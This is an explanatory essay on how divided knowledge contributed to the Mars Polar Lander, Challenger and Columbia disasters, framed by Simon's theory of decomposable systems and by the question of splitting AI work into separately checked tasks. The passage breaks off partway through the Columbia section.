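# Engineering disasters caused by divided knowledge: Challenger, Columbia, the Boeing 737 MAX, and what they imply for AI work split into small tasks

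## What does it mean that nobody understood the whole system?

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The shuttle Columbia disintegrated over the southern United States while returning from orbit on 1 February 2003, killing another seven. The third case involves two crashes of a new airliner model, the Boeing 737 MAX. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed southeast of Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. Accounts of all three cases often conclude that people in the organizations involved had the facts needed to see the danger, but no person or group had all of those facts together. This condition can be called divided knowledge.

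The question now comes up about AI too, because some proposals would split a large job into small parts among many AI systems, each with a limited view of the whole, and have someone check the parts one at a time. If divided knowledge destroyed the shuttles and the airliners, work organized this way might fail for the same reason.

Taken literally, "nobody understood the whole system" is true of almost every large machine, including the ones that work. An airliner, for example, contains far more detail than one person can know. The claim must therefore be more precise before it can explain an accident, and making it precise starts with understanding why engineers divide work.

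### Why engineers divide work, and when it is safe

The classic argument comes from Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), which imagines two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds each watch in one run, and if he is interrupted, the unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten groups into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only the group he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus finishes about 44 of every million watches he starts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰), while Hora finishes about nine of every ten groups (0.99¹⁰). Hora has to complete 111 groups per watch, but by Simon's rough arithmetic Tempus still takes about four thousand times as long to finish one.

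Simon's other example, a safe, is closer to how engineers test things. The lock has ten dials with a hundred settings each, so a blind search would take fifty billion billion tries on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to five hundred. Engineers hope that passing a component test is like hearing a click, so that they can leave that part alone while they work on the others. This works only if the dials are independent. If the correct setting of the third dial changed with the position of the seventh, the safe could stay locked even after every dial had clicked.

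Engineers try to create that independence by fixing interfaces. An interface is the agreed point where one team's part meets another's, together with what each team may assume about the other's part. It can be a bolt pattern, a voltage or a timing guarantee. Once the interface is fixed, a team can build its part without knowing how the neighbouring parts work inside. It can also run local checks, which test or review one part against that part's own requirements. A whole-system check examines how all the parts and the people who operate them behave together. Local checks cannot catch dangerous interactions, which are harms that arise from how parts work together although each part meets its own requirements.

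Simon called the favourable condition near-decomposability, meaning that interactions within each part are strong and those between parts are weak but not negligible. He illustrated it with a building that loses no heat to the outside. Its rooms have well-insulated walls, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room reach nearly the same temperature after a few hours, while the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

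The mathematics uses a table that gives, for each pair of cubicles, the rate at which heat flows between them per degree of difference. The rate is high for neighbours in the same room, below some limit ε for neighbours across a room wall, and zero for cubicles that share no wall. Each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only in an aggregate way, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building. The same results hold for any system with a table of this shape. Simon thought that departmental boundaries in an organization play much the same role as the room walls.

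Simon wrote that "vanishingly few" of all imaginable systems have this property, though he argued that such systems are common in nature. He also expected that when people describe a complex thing as an outline of parts and subparts, they will lose the details that link a subpart of one part to a subpart of another, because the outline has no place for them.

Later critics go further. Howd (2018), in *Disaster equals energy plus misinformation*, repeats a warning from the sociologist Barry Turner's 1978 book *Man-Made Disasters* that an organization builds in the potential for catastrophe when it coordinates its decision-makers by having them all agree to neglect the same kind of consideration. An interface is roughly that sort of agreement. *Simon on complexity* (2013) judges Simon's account significantly incomplete beside newer theories of complex adaptive systems. For engineering, the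 weak point is fairly specific. A small leak of heat has a small effect in the building, but a connection in a machine that carries almost nothing for the entire flight can still determine how the flight ends.

### A small example: Mars Polar Lander

Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, arrived at Mars on 3 December 1999 and never made contact from the surface. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California managed the project, and Lockheed Martin Astronautics was the prime contractor. To save money, the project had left out any radio link during the descent, so no flight data show what happened. In JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), a review board identified seven plausible failures and had "little doubt" that the probable cause was the descent engines shutting off too early. Young, who chaired a second review team, gave the House Science Committee the same probable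 cause in *Testimony of Thomas Young*.

Under the mission's public plan, *Entry, Descent And Landing*, the engines would burn for about 40 seconds and stop when sensors in the footpads detected the ground. They had to stop within 50 milliseconds of contact, or the lander might tip over. JPL's board reconstructed the probable sequence as follows.

1. At about 1,500 metres, with the lander still under its parachute, the three legs unfolded. The movement made the magnetic sensor in at least one leg give a false contact signal. In tests such signals lasted 5 to 33 milliseconds on average.
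2. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and treated two contact readings in a row as touchdown. A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more always produced two such readings, and one shorter than 10 never did. The software stored "touchdown" for that leg.
3. The false signal ended, but the stored value stayed.
4. About a minute later, at 40 metres, the software checked for broken sensors. It would have rejected any sensor that showed contact at that moment. None did, so all of them passed.
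5. Three conditions now held: a stored touchdown, a healthy sensor, and permission to act below 40 metres. The software shut off the engines.
6. The lander fell the rest of the way and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second. The planned speed was 2.4.

Nearly every part of this did its own job.

| Part | What it had to do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Leg sensor | Signal contact with the ground | Worked, but also gave a brief signal as the leg unfolded |
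| Sampling routine | Read the sensors 100 times a second from before entry, to keep the processor's load constant | Complied, and so read them while the legs unfolded |
| Sensor test | Reject any sensor that shows contact on two readings at 40 metres | Complied, a minute after the false signal had ended |
| Touchdown rule | Act on two consecutive contact readings from a good sensor | Complied, with readings a minute old |
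| Altitude rule | Use no sensor data above 40 metres | Missing from the software specification, so no part carried it out |

The gap was the altitude rule, which was in the requirements for the whole lander. The rule was meant to guard against failed sensors and false signals, but its wording mentioned neither, and staff left it out when they carried the requirements over into the software specification. Testers then checked the software against that specification, so no test covered the rule. One more line of code to reset the stored value would have prevented the shutdown, and the team working on the next lander added it.

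A test of the legs showed the false signal on 16 June 1997. The review of the touchdown code took place two weeks later, on 30 June, without the engineer responsible for the sensors, who would probably have known about the signal. In Simon's terms, the dangerous link ran from a component inside a leg to a single stored value inside the flight software, a detail that an outline of the lander would leave out. Averaged over the eleven-month flight, the link was very weak, since the signal lasted only a few hundredths of a second, but it had a large effect because the software stored the value.

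Whole-system checks also missed the fault. On 4 June 1998 engineers unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but the sensors were wired incorrectly because of an error in a wiring drawing. Technicians corrected the wiring, pushed up on the footpads and saw the software register touchdown, but the unfolding was never repeated. In another test, engineers simulated a sensor stuck permanently on. The software correctly rejected it, which gave the engineers some confidence in the design.

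The last chance to catch the fault came after Mars Climate Orbiter, the lander's sister spacecraft, was lost in September 1999. JPL assembled more than 50 senior specialists to draw up a fault tree, which starts with the loss of the vehicle and traces everything that could cause it. Their tree included a premature touchdown signal. Lockheed Martin's description of the software and its testing left them with no concerns, but it did not match what the software actually did. A paper review of a whole system depends on accurate descriptions of its parts. The fault was found by accident during work on the next lander, when a test engineer pressed the touchdown button too early, released it, and was surprised to see the engines stop anyway.

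### Three states of missing knowledge

After an accident, investigators can look at all the facts together, so almost any disaster looks like a failure to combine them. Turner, as quoted by Howd, describes parties who are "unable to obtain precisely the same information about that problem". This description covers several situations that call for different remedies, and the lander project contained examples of each.

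Sometimes nobody knows the missing fact. No one repeated the leg test with the correct wiring, so no one at JPL or Lockheed Martin had seen how the flight software responded to the legs unfolding. Better communication could not have supplied that result, because somebody had to run the test to get it.

In other cases, knowledge is divided in the strict sense: somebody has the fact, but the person who decides does not. The mechanical engineers had the test results from June 1997, but the software designers had never heard of the false signal. JPL's board suspected that both groups had failed to share information. The mechanical staff may not have passed on their results in time, and the software staff may not have explained how their code would use the signal, which left the mechanical staff with no reason to think it mattered. This can happen without anyone hiding anything. The sociologist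 Diane Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organization's ordinary structure conceals information. The project also had to land on Mars for about half the cost of Mars Pathfinder, an earlier lander. Much of the staff worked 60-hour weeks, and many key technical areas had only one person each. In the opinion of JPL's board, these conditions led to the breakdown in communication between groups.

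Sometimes the decision-maker has the relevant fact and discounts it. Two small probes called Deep Space 2, built to strike the ground at about 200 metres per second, travelled to Mars with the lander and were also lost. The project had planned an impact test of a complete, powered probe but dropped it, partly to protect the schedule. Senior managers at JPL and NASA headquarters agreed to go without the test after a full discussion at a risk review in June 1998, so everyone who needed to know about the omission did. (The board found no probable cause for the loss of the probes, so it is unknown whether the test would have saved them.) Passing more information upward does little to improve a decision of this kind, which depends on who has the authority to accept a risk and what pressure they are under.

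The last two states can be hard to tell apart, because a person can receive a fact without seeing what it means. JPL's board guessed that if someone had told the lander's systems engineer about the false signal, the engineer might well have thought the problem was already solved, since the requirements for the whole lander ruled out any use of sensor data above 40 metres. To see the danger, the engineer would also have needed to know that this restriction was missing from the software specification.

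## Why was Challenger launched after engineers had warned about the cold?

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Freezing weather was forecast, and they thought cold rubber seals might let hot gas escape through a joint in a booster. Later that night their managers reversed the advice. The presidential inquiry, known as the Rogers Commission, concluded in its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* that the joint between the two lower segments of the right booster had failed. According to the inquiry's findings, as printed in the Los Angeles Times (1986), gas began to leak at or just after ignition and eventually weakened or pierced the external fuel tank, and the vehicle broke up.

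### How the joint was supposed to seal

Each booster was a steel tube packed with solid fuel. Workers at the launch site stacked it from four segments, connected by what were called field joints. At each joint, a steel tongue around the rim of one segment fitted into a slot around the rim of the next. Two rubber O-rings, each 0.28 inch (7 mm) thick, sat in grooves around the joint to seal the narrow gap between the steel surfaces. Putty shielded the rings from the burning fuel.

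The rings had to move into the gap to seal it. When the motor lit, the rising pressure was supposed to drive the putty forward and compress the air in front of the first, or primary, ring. That air would push the ring into the gap. If the primary ring failed, gas would push the secondary ring into place in the same way.

Thiokol also expected the pressure to press the steel surfaces together. But when its engineers filled a test case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor in 1977, the surfaces moved apart by as much as 0.052 inch. Engineers called this joint rotation. It mattered most for the secondary ring, which could lose contact with the steel once the joint had opened. In August 1985, Brian Russell of Thiokol told Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters for NASA, that the secondary ring would seal if needed during the first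 170 milliseconds after ignition. The chance of it sealing fell between 170 and 330 milliseconds, he reported, and was slight from then until 600.

Cold could use up that time because a cold ring springs back too slowly to follow the steel as it moves. Thiokol measured this in 1985 by squeezing an O-ring between two plates and then separating them at roughly the speed of the opening joint. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. The results showed how much of its spring the rubber lost as it cooled, but not that every launch at 75°F would leak, since in flight gas pressure also pushes the ring into place. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals at Thiokol, compared sealing a crack with cold rubber to pushing a brick into it, and sealing it with warm rubber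 to pushing in a sponge.

### Objections before the first flight

Marshall's own engineers objected to the joint years before any shuttle flew. In October 1977 one of them, Leon Ray, called leaving the design unchanged unacceptable and recommended a redesign. He wrote two memos, in January 1978 and January 1979, which his branch chief signed and sent to Marshall's chief engineer for the motor. The Rogers Commission found no reply to either memo, and Thiokol apparently never received copies. In February 1979 Ray took his data to two companies that made O-rings. Officials at one said the gap in the joint was larger than any in their experience. There is no record that Thiokol learned of the visits.

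Some of the same information did reach the official hazard classification, the severity grade that decides how much backup a part must have. In 1980 NASA graded the joint 1R, meaning that its failure could destroy the shuttle but that it had a backup. According to the entry, nobody knew whether the backup would seal once the motor passed about 40 percent of its maximum pressure. After further tests, Marshall removed the R in December 1982, which meant the joint no longer counted as having a backup. NASA's rules required one for this kind of system, so senior officials signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch.

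The new grade changed few minds. Glynn Lunney, who managed the shuttle program at the time, told the Rogers Commission that he approved the waiver believing there would be two working seals except when the parts' dimensions combined badly. Booster managers at Marshall thought the same, and some documents at Marshall and Thiokol still listed the joint as 1R long afterwards. Although anyone who read the new entry could see that the second seal might not work, the people who signed it mostly took it as a warning about an unlikely extreme.

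### Five years of damaged seals

Ships recovered the boosters from the sea after each flight, so engineers could inspect the rings in the field joints and in the joint that connects the nozzle to the motor. They found erosion, where hot gas had eaten away part of a ring, and blow-by, where gas had passed a ring before it sealed and left soot behind the ring.

| Launch | Joint temperature | Damage | Response |
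|---|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | 70°F | 0.053 inch eroded from a primary ring in a field joint, the first erosion in flight | No mention in the top-level review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | 57°F | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | NASA accepted some erosion on future flights |
| January 1985 | 53°F | Blow-by in two field joints, and heat damage to a secondary ring for the first time | Thiokol named cold as a factor and judged the condition acceptable |
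| April 1985 | 75°F | A primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inch; the secondary ring eroded but held | Marshall set a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for each flight |
| October 1985 | 75°F | Blow-by in two field joints | No mention in the top-level review before the next flight |

The original design allowed for no erosion. After the 1984 damage, Thiokol calculated that a ring could lose at most 0.090 inch, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inch missing would still seal. NASA treated the difference of about five percent as a safety margin. The nozzle ring from April 1985 had lost nearly twice the calculated maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, explained that the calculation applied only to rings that had sealed, and this one had not. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the inquiry, suggested to him that the result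 should have cast doubt on the analysis of the field joints too. Vaughan calls this gradual acceptance of damage the normalization of deviance.

One cause of the erosion was a test of the joints themselves. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the two rings to confirm that they would hold. At low pressure the putty could hide a bad ring, so NASA and Thiokol raised the test pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure blew holes through the putty, and at ignition hot gas shot through these holes in narrow jets at the primary ring. The share of flights with damage in a nozzle joint rose from 12 percent to 56 percent when the test pressure there was raised to 100, and to 88 percent when it was raised to 200. The test also pushed the primary ring to the wrong side of its groove. The U.S. House of Representatives, in its own investigation, thought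 Challenger's ring was probably in that position at launch.

This was a dangerous interaction, because a test that made sense for the rings damaged the putty that protected them. Russell told the inquiry that Thiokol had realized this, and Mulloy agreed that the test made holes in the putty. They knowingly kept the higher pressure because it was their only way to be sure that the primary ring could seal.

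Higher-level reviews received less of the evidence about cold. After the January 1985 flight, Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made blow-by more likely. The analysis filled 18 pages at a Marshall review but only one page at the top-level review on 21 February, and that page did not mention temperature. On 31 July Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, that if a field joint behaved as the April nozzle joint had, success or failure would be a toss-up and a failure would kill the crew. In the copy held by the Online Ethics Center, J. R. Kapp, Thiokol's manager of applied mechanics, added his agreement.

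On 19 August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall managers briefed NASA Headquarters on every known case of O-ring erosion. They described the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint as "most critical" but advised that it was safe to keep flying. The Rogers Commission judged that the erosion history was enough to require a repair before the next flight. The briefing bypassed Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager at Johnson Space Center in Houston, who stood between Marshall and Headquarters in the launch chain.

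Thiokol then set up a task force to fix the seals, but only eight to ten engineers were really committed to it. Robert Ebeling, who managed the assembly of the motors, began his report of 1 October with the word "HELP!" By December he thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had a repair. He told the other members of the task force, but testified that he had not told the right people. That month Thiokol asked Marshall to close the erosion problems in its tracking system, although the repair was far from ready. Russell said that Marshall had asked Thiokol to make the request. Mulloy said that he refused the request, and that staff marked the problem closed by mistake on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger flew.

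### The night of the teleconference

Crosswinds stopped a launch attempt on 27 January. A Marshall manager then asked whether Thiokol had any worries about the cold. When the question reached Ebeling in Utah, he called his colleagues together at about 2:30 p.m. Eastern time. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy Space Center in Florida, obtained a forecast of 22°F before dawn and 26°F at the planned launch time. He asked Thiokol to prepare a recommendation and said that engineers, not program managers, should make it.

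People came away from a first call at 5:45 p.m. with different impressions. Judson Lovingood, the deputy shuttle projects manager at Marshall, understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay, while his superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol had only raised questions that needed study. Lovingood suggested bringing in Marshall's director and alerting Aldrich, but Reinartz decided not to alert Aldrich.

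The main call began at 8:45 p.m. with 34 people at three sites. Fourteen were at Thiokol's plant in Utah, including Boisjoly, Ebeling, Lund and the senior vice president, Jerald Mason. Fifteen were at Marshall, including George Hardy, its deputy director of science and engineering. Mulloy, Reinartz, McDonald and two others were at Kennedy. Thiokol's engineers reviewed the history of O-ring damage. They worried that if the cold slowed the primary ring, gas might get past it when the secondary ring could no longer seal. Lund closed by recommending against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F, their lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's booster program manager, supported him.

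NASA's managers attacked the reasoning on several points:

- Someone on the line pointed out that gas had also passed the seals on the October 1985 flight, at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the soot from the cold flight was blacker and covered more of the joint. When asked to put a number on his concern, he said he could not.
- Two bench tests at 30°F had shown a ring sealing in time. They used a full-size ring and groove, but not a real joint.
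- No launch rule covered the temperature of the joints. Mulloy thought it wrong to invent one on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it, and said that with a 53°F limit NASA might not be able to launch until April.
- Reinartz understood that the motor was qualified from 40°F to 90°F.

A temperature limit for one part can mislead people about another. McDonald objected that launching in the twenties would be far below the 40°F limit. Mulloy answered that the limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine", because so much fuel insulates itself and would barely cool in a few hours, even in very cold air. A booster could therefore meet the fuel requirement while its seals froze. Mulloy testified to the Rogers Commission that a separate launch rule set a limit of 31°F for the air.

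Hardy said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately. McDonald told the Rogers Commission that NASA had directed Thiokol to reassess its data, which Mulloy denied.

The private discussion lasted about half an hour, with every site's line on mute. Arnold Thompson, who supervised the design of the motor cases, sketched the joint for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot, but neither persuaded them. Mason said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers argued that a ring with 0.125 inch cut out of it, well over twice the worst erosion in any field joint, had sealed in tests, and that the secondary ring would be in position if the primary was slow. The second argument held only if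 the delay stayed within the first fraction of a second, which the engineers doubted. Neither side had measured a cold ring in a real joint as it opened.

Four managers, including Lund, made the final decision. Lund later told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol normally had to prove it was ready to fly, but that night its people had slipped into trying to prove that the motor would fail, which they could not do. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out the case for launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody on the call spoke. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer in the Utah room had argued for the launch.

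### Who did not hear about the objection?

McDonald kept arguing after the call. He told Mulloy and Reinartz that he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry, and he also urged them to wait because of ice on the pad and rough seas where ships would recover the boosters. Around 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich. They discussed the ice and the ships but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy later said that the O-rings were a matter for his own level of management, which had resolved it without breaking any launch rule.

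Four officials therefore knew nothing of Thiokol's objection, as they confirmed to the Rogers Commission: Aldrich; Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at Headquarters; Gene Thomas, the launch director; and Richard Smith, the director of Kennedy. William Lucas, Marshall's director, heard at 5 a.m. that some people at Thiokol had worried about the cold and that Thiokol and Marshall now agreed. He saw Kilminster's written recommendation but told nobody higher up because he had no formal place in the launch chain.

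Managers were also not told how cold the boosters were. Between 7 and 9 a.m. inspectors at the launch pad measured surface temperatures of about 25°F on the left booster and about 8°F near the bottom of the right one, the end where the joint later failed. They did not report the readings because no launch rule covered surface temperature. When managers met at 9 a.m., they discussed ice. Rockwell, the company that built the orbiter, said it could not assure them that flying was safe, and NASA's managers did not take this as a refusal. The inquiry found that the ice played no part in the accident. Challenger lifted off at 11:38 a.m.

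The Rogers Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that the responsible officials would have launched if they had known everything. Thomas was firmer, and said he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known about that limit. Such claims are easier to make after an accident, and Headquarters had let flights continue after the August briefing. But in August Thiokol had advised that it was safe to fly, while on 27 January it at first advised against launching. By Hardy's account, that advice would have stopped the launch if Thiokol had not changed its mind.

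### What the flight record could show

The participants that night compared only flights on which the seals had suffered damage. Seven earlier flights had damage in a field joint, at joint temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, and those temperatures alone do not show a clear effect of cold. The comparison left out the undamaged flights, all of which had flown at 66°F or above. The Rogers Commission counted damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on three of the twenty at 66°F or above. One of those twenty should not count, because its boosters sank and nobody could inspect them.

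If temperature made no difference and the seven damaged flights fell at random among the 23 whose boosters were recovered, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be damaged is 7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20, or about 0.4 percent. Readers can use the inquiry's flight table to repeat the calculation with other ways of counting.

| Flights and joints counted | Damaged at 53–63°F | Damaged at 66–81°F | Chance that all four cold flights would be among the damaged ones |
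|---|---|---|---|
| Field joints, all recovered boosters | 4 of 4 | 3 of 19 | 0.4% |
| Field joints, only after the leak test there rose to 200 pounds per square inch | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 | 1% |
| Field and nozzle joints, all recovered boosters | 4 of 4 | 10 of 19 | 11% |

Holes in the putty from the higher test pressure are unlikely to fully explain the damage on the four cold flights. All four came after the pressure was increased, but so did the warm flights in the second row, which had far less damage. The link between cold and damage is much weaker when the nozzle joints are included. The field joints are the better guide to what happened to Challenger, but people who were used to seeing damage in both kinds of joint had some reason to miss the link.

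The Rogers Commission concluded that a careful analysis would have revealed the connection between O-ring damage and cold, and that neither NASA nor Thiokol had done one. The engineers in Utah had only an afternoon to assemble their charts, some of them handwritten. But both organizations had known since early 1985 that temperature might matter, so they had almost a year to set out the whole record.

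Even a complete chart would have left two gaps in the evidence. No shuttle had flown with its joints below 53°F, and the inquiry put Challenger's at 31°F, so any estimate of the danger had to extrapolate by 22 degrees. Also, most of the recorded damage was erosion, while the engineers were mainly worried about blow-by, which had occurred in a field joint on only two flights, one at 53°F and one at 75°F. Two flights were too few for any statistical method to show much, and Boisjoly based his case on what he had seen in the joints and on how rubber behaves in the cold.

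### Who held which fact?

Thiokol's engineers saw the danger, explained how it would arise and recommended against the launch, so the claim that no party understood how the pieces interacted is only partly true of Challenger. Aldrich, Moore and Thomas gave the final approval without knowing of the objection, but Mulloy, Reinartz, Hardy and Thiokol's managers heard the engineers' argument directly and did not accept it. Fewer people knew each fact at each higher level of the launch chain. Only one fact was missing at every level, because nobody had made the comparison that would have revealed it.

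| Fact | Thiokol engineers | Thiokol managers | Marshall's booster managers | Aldrich and Moore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The backup seal might not work once the joint opened | Knew | Knew, but relied on it early in ignition | Knew, but expected it to work in most cases | Their offices had signed the 1983 waiver |
| Cold rubber seals more slowly | Knew from their 1985 tests | Knew | Knew from Thiokol's letter of August 1985 and the teleconference | Did not know of Thiokol's concern |
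| Marshall had set a launch constraint and waived it six times | Denied knowing, though Thiokol letters cited the record | Denied knowing | Mulloy set it and waived it | Did not know |
| Thiokol first advised against launching below 53°F | Knew | Knew | Knew | Did not know |
| Engineers still objected after the reversal | Knew | Knew | Heard McDonald's objections at Kennedy, but not the argument in Utah | Did not know |
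| How often seals suffered damage at each temperature, across all flights | Had not worked it out | Had not worked it out | Had not worked it out | Had not worked it out |

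## Why did nobody find out how badly Columbia's wing was damaged?

During Columbia's last flight, nobody at NASA knew whether the left wing had a hole in it. Engineers knew by the second day that something large had hit the wing. NASA and contractor staff asked three times for pictures from military satellites or ground telescopes, but the military never took any. Unlike Challenger's managers, who had heard a warning and rejected it, Columbia's managers turned down a way of finding out about the damage, partly because they did not know who was asking.

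### The strike

The shuttle's external tank held liquid oxygen at −297°F and liquid hydrogen at −423°F. Foam insulation kept ice from forming on the outside of the tank, because ice could break off at launch and damage the orbiter, the winged vehicle that carried the crew. Workers applied most of the foam by machine, but they shaped the pieces over some fittings by hand, including two ramps at the bipod, the forward attachment between the tank and the orbiter.

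According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), a piece of foam came off the left bipod ramp 81.7 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003. It breached the front edge of the left wing near the lower half of panel 8, one of a row of heat-resistant panels made of reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC). When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, superheated air came through the breach and melted the wing's aluminum structure from the inside. The orbiter broke up 16 minutes before it was due to land.

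Boeing engineers estimated from launch film that the foam measured either 20 by 20 by 2 inches or 20 by 16 by 6 inches and hit at about 750 feet per second (511 miles per hour). The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found these estimates remarkably accurate and put the volume at about 1,200 cubic inches. At the density Boeing used, a piece that size weighs about 1.7 pounds. In July 2003 investigators fired a foam block of that weight at a shuttle wing panel at about 530 miles per hour, and it made a hole roughly 16 inches across. Until then, many people at NASA had believed foam could not seriously harm the panels.

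### How foam loss became a maintenance matter

NASA's original design requirements allowed no debris to come off the part of the tank where it could endanger the orbiter. The designers assumed only tiny pieces would hit the heat shield, so it had to withstand impacts of just 0.006 foot-pounds. The foam that hit Columbia carried about 14,500 foot-pounds, though at a shallow angle only part of that energy would go into the wing.

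Debris violated the requirement starting with the first flight in 1981, after which workers replaced more than 300 of the heat-shield tiles on the orbiter's underside. Over the life of the program, orbiters returned with an average of 143 marks on their tiles. Each safe landing made the damage look more like something to repair between flights.

NASA's paperwork changed in the same way. When a bipod ramp lost a large piece in June 1983, NASA recorded an "in-flight anomaly", which meant that someone had to resolve the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. Managers closed the anomaly because workers had repaired the orbiter's tiles, but the documents listed no correction to the foam. After another large loss in 1992, two offices closed the same problem on different grounds. The office responsible for how the shuttle's parts worked together called the damage an "accepted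 risk", meaning a real danger that NASA was willing to tolerate. The tank project called the foam loss "not a flight or safety issue". Over time, people came to use the two labels almost interchangeably.

Some evidence suggested otherwise. In December 1988, debris from a booster knocked a tile off the shuttle Atlantis. Its commander told the board that hot gas might have burned through the skin if a thick aluminum plate had not happened to be under the missing tile. In March 1992, something gouged an RCC panel on Atlantis's right wing. NASA concluded that debris in orbit had most likely hit the panel, and closed the case.

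The last warning came in October 2002, two flights before Columbia's, when a piece of bipod foam about a foot long gouged the insulation on one of Atlantis's boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended recording the foam loss as an anomaly, as NASA had done for every earlier known loss of bipod foam. A group chaired by Ron Dittemore, the shuttle program manager, instead asked the tank project for a study and let the due date slip until after Columbia's flight.

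At the launch review on 31 October 2002, managers agreed to keep flying. The tank project wrongly told them that the ramp's design had not changed. NASA's safety office estimated a 99 percent chance that no foam would come off the same area, but it had left out three earlier losses and included the right-hand ramp, which had never been seen to shed foam. Cameras captured the left ramp clearly on 72 flights, including Columbia's last, and foam was missing on seven of them, or about 10 percent. Two of the seven losses were found only after the accident. Even the four on record at the time of the review gave a rate of about 6 percent.

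### What the Crater model predicted

Photo analysts at Marshall spotted the strike on Friday 17 January, but they could not see the damage. Of the three tracking cameras that could have helped, one had lost track of the shuttle, one was out of focus because of a badly maintained lens, and one showed only the top of the wing. The analysts e-mailed a video clip to hundreds of people. That afternoon Ralph Roe, who managed vehicle engineering for the shuttle program, met Bill Reeves of United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran most shuttle operations. They decided the problem could wait until after the holiday weekend, but Boeing's engineers worked on it anyway.

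United Space Alliance classified the strike as "out of family", meaning outside past experience. Under NASA's procedures, this called for a "Tiger Team" with written duties and a clear link to the program's managers. Engineers from NASA, Boeing and United Space Alliance instead formed a Debris Assessment Team, led by Rodney Rocha of NASA and Pam Madera of United Space Alliance. The board considered them the right people for the job, but no program manager directed their work. Managers gave them little beyond a deadline of 24 January.

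To estimate the damage, Boeing used a formula called Crater. Engineers had developed the original version in 1966 to predict the pits that tiny meteoroids would make in Apollo spacecraft, and later adapted it to shuttle tiles. They mostly used it on launch day to judge whether small pieces of ice from the tank were dangerous. The formula gives the depth p to which an object will penetrate a tile:

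p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ^0.27 × (V − V₀)^(2/3) ÷ (S^(1/4) × T^(1/6))

L, d and ρ are the object's length, diameter and density. V is the part of its velocity directed into the surface, and V₀ is the velocity needed to break the tile's coating. S and T are the tile's compressive strength and density. If two pieces of foam have the same proportions and hit in the same way, doubling the diameter doubles the predicted depth. Engineers had checked that relationship only for small objects.

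| Quantity | Range in which engineers had validated Crater | Columbia's foam |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | About 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 |

The foam was about 400 times larger than the largest test object. At the time, the team estimated that it was up to 640 times larger, based on the larger of Boeing's two estimates. The tests had also used single tiles, while a large piece of foam could hit several at once.

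The Boeing engineer in Houston who ran Crater had formal training but had used the program only twice before, and he doubted that it suited a piece of foam this size. A more experienced Boeing group in Huntington Beach, California, had always performed or supervised these analyses, but Boeing had just finished moving the work to Houston. Columbia's flight was the first without the California group's direct involvement, and the Houston engineer did not consult them.

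Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick, which would have exposed the orbiter's aluminum skin to the heat of re-entry. The team discounted this prediction because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small objects, and because it did not account for the denser lower layer of each tile, which is much stronger than the rest. Both facts were true, but the team had no experiment or theory showing that the lower layer would stop an object 400 times larger than any in the tests.

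For the RCC panels, the team used a similar formula that engineers had calibrated in 1984 by firing small cylinders of ice. It predicted that an object would penetrate a panel if it hit at more than 15 degrees. Another group had worked out where the foam might have gone, and in only one of its scenarios did the foam hit a panel, at an angle of 21 degrees. Foam is less dense than ice, so the team judged that it would not penetrate at angles up to 21 degrees, a limit just high enough to rule out that scenario. Some engineers were uncomfortable with the judgment, but the team did no other analysis of the panels and concentrated on the tiles.

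### Three requests for pictures

Pictures of the wing could have replaced much of this guesswork. The crew could not see the damaged part from inside, and Columbia had no robotic arm on this flight, so the only other way to inspect it was a spacewalk.

| Date | Request | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
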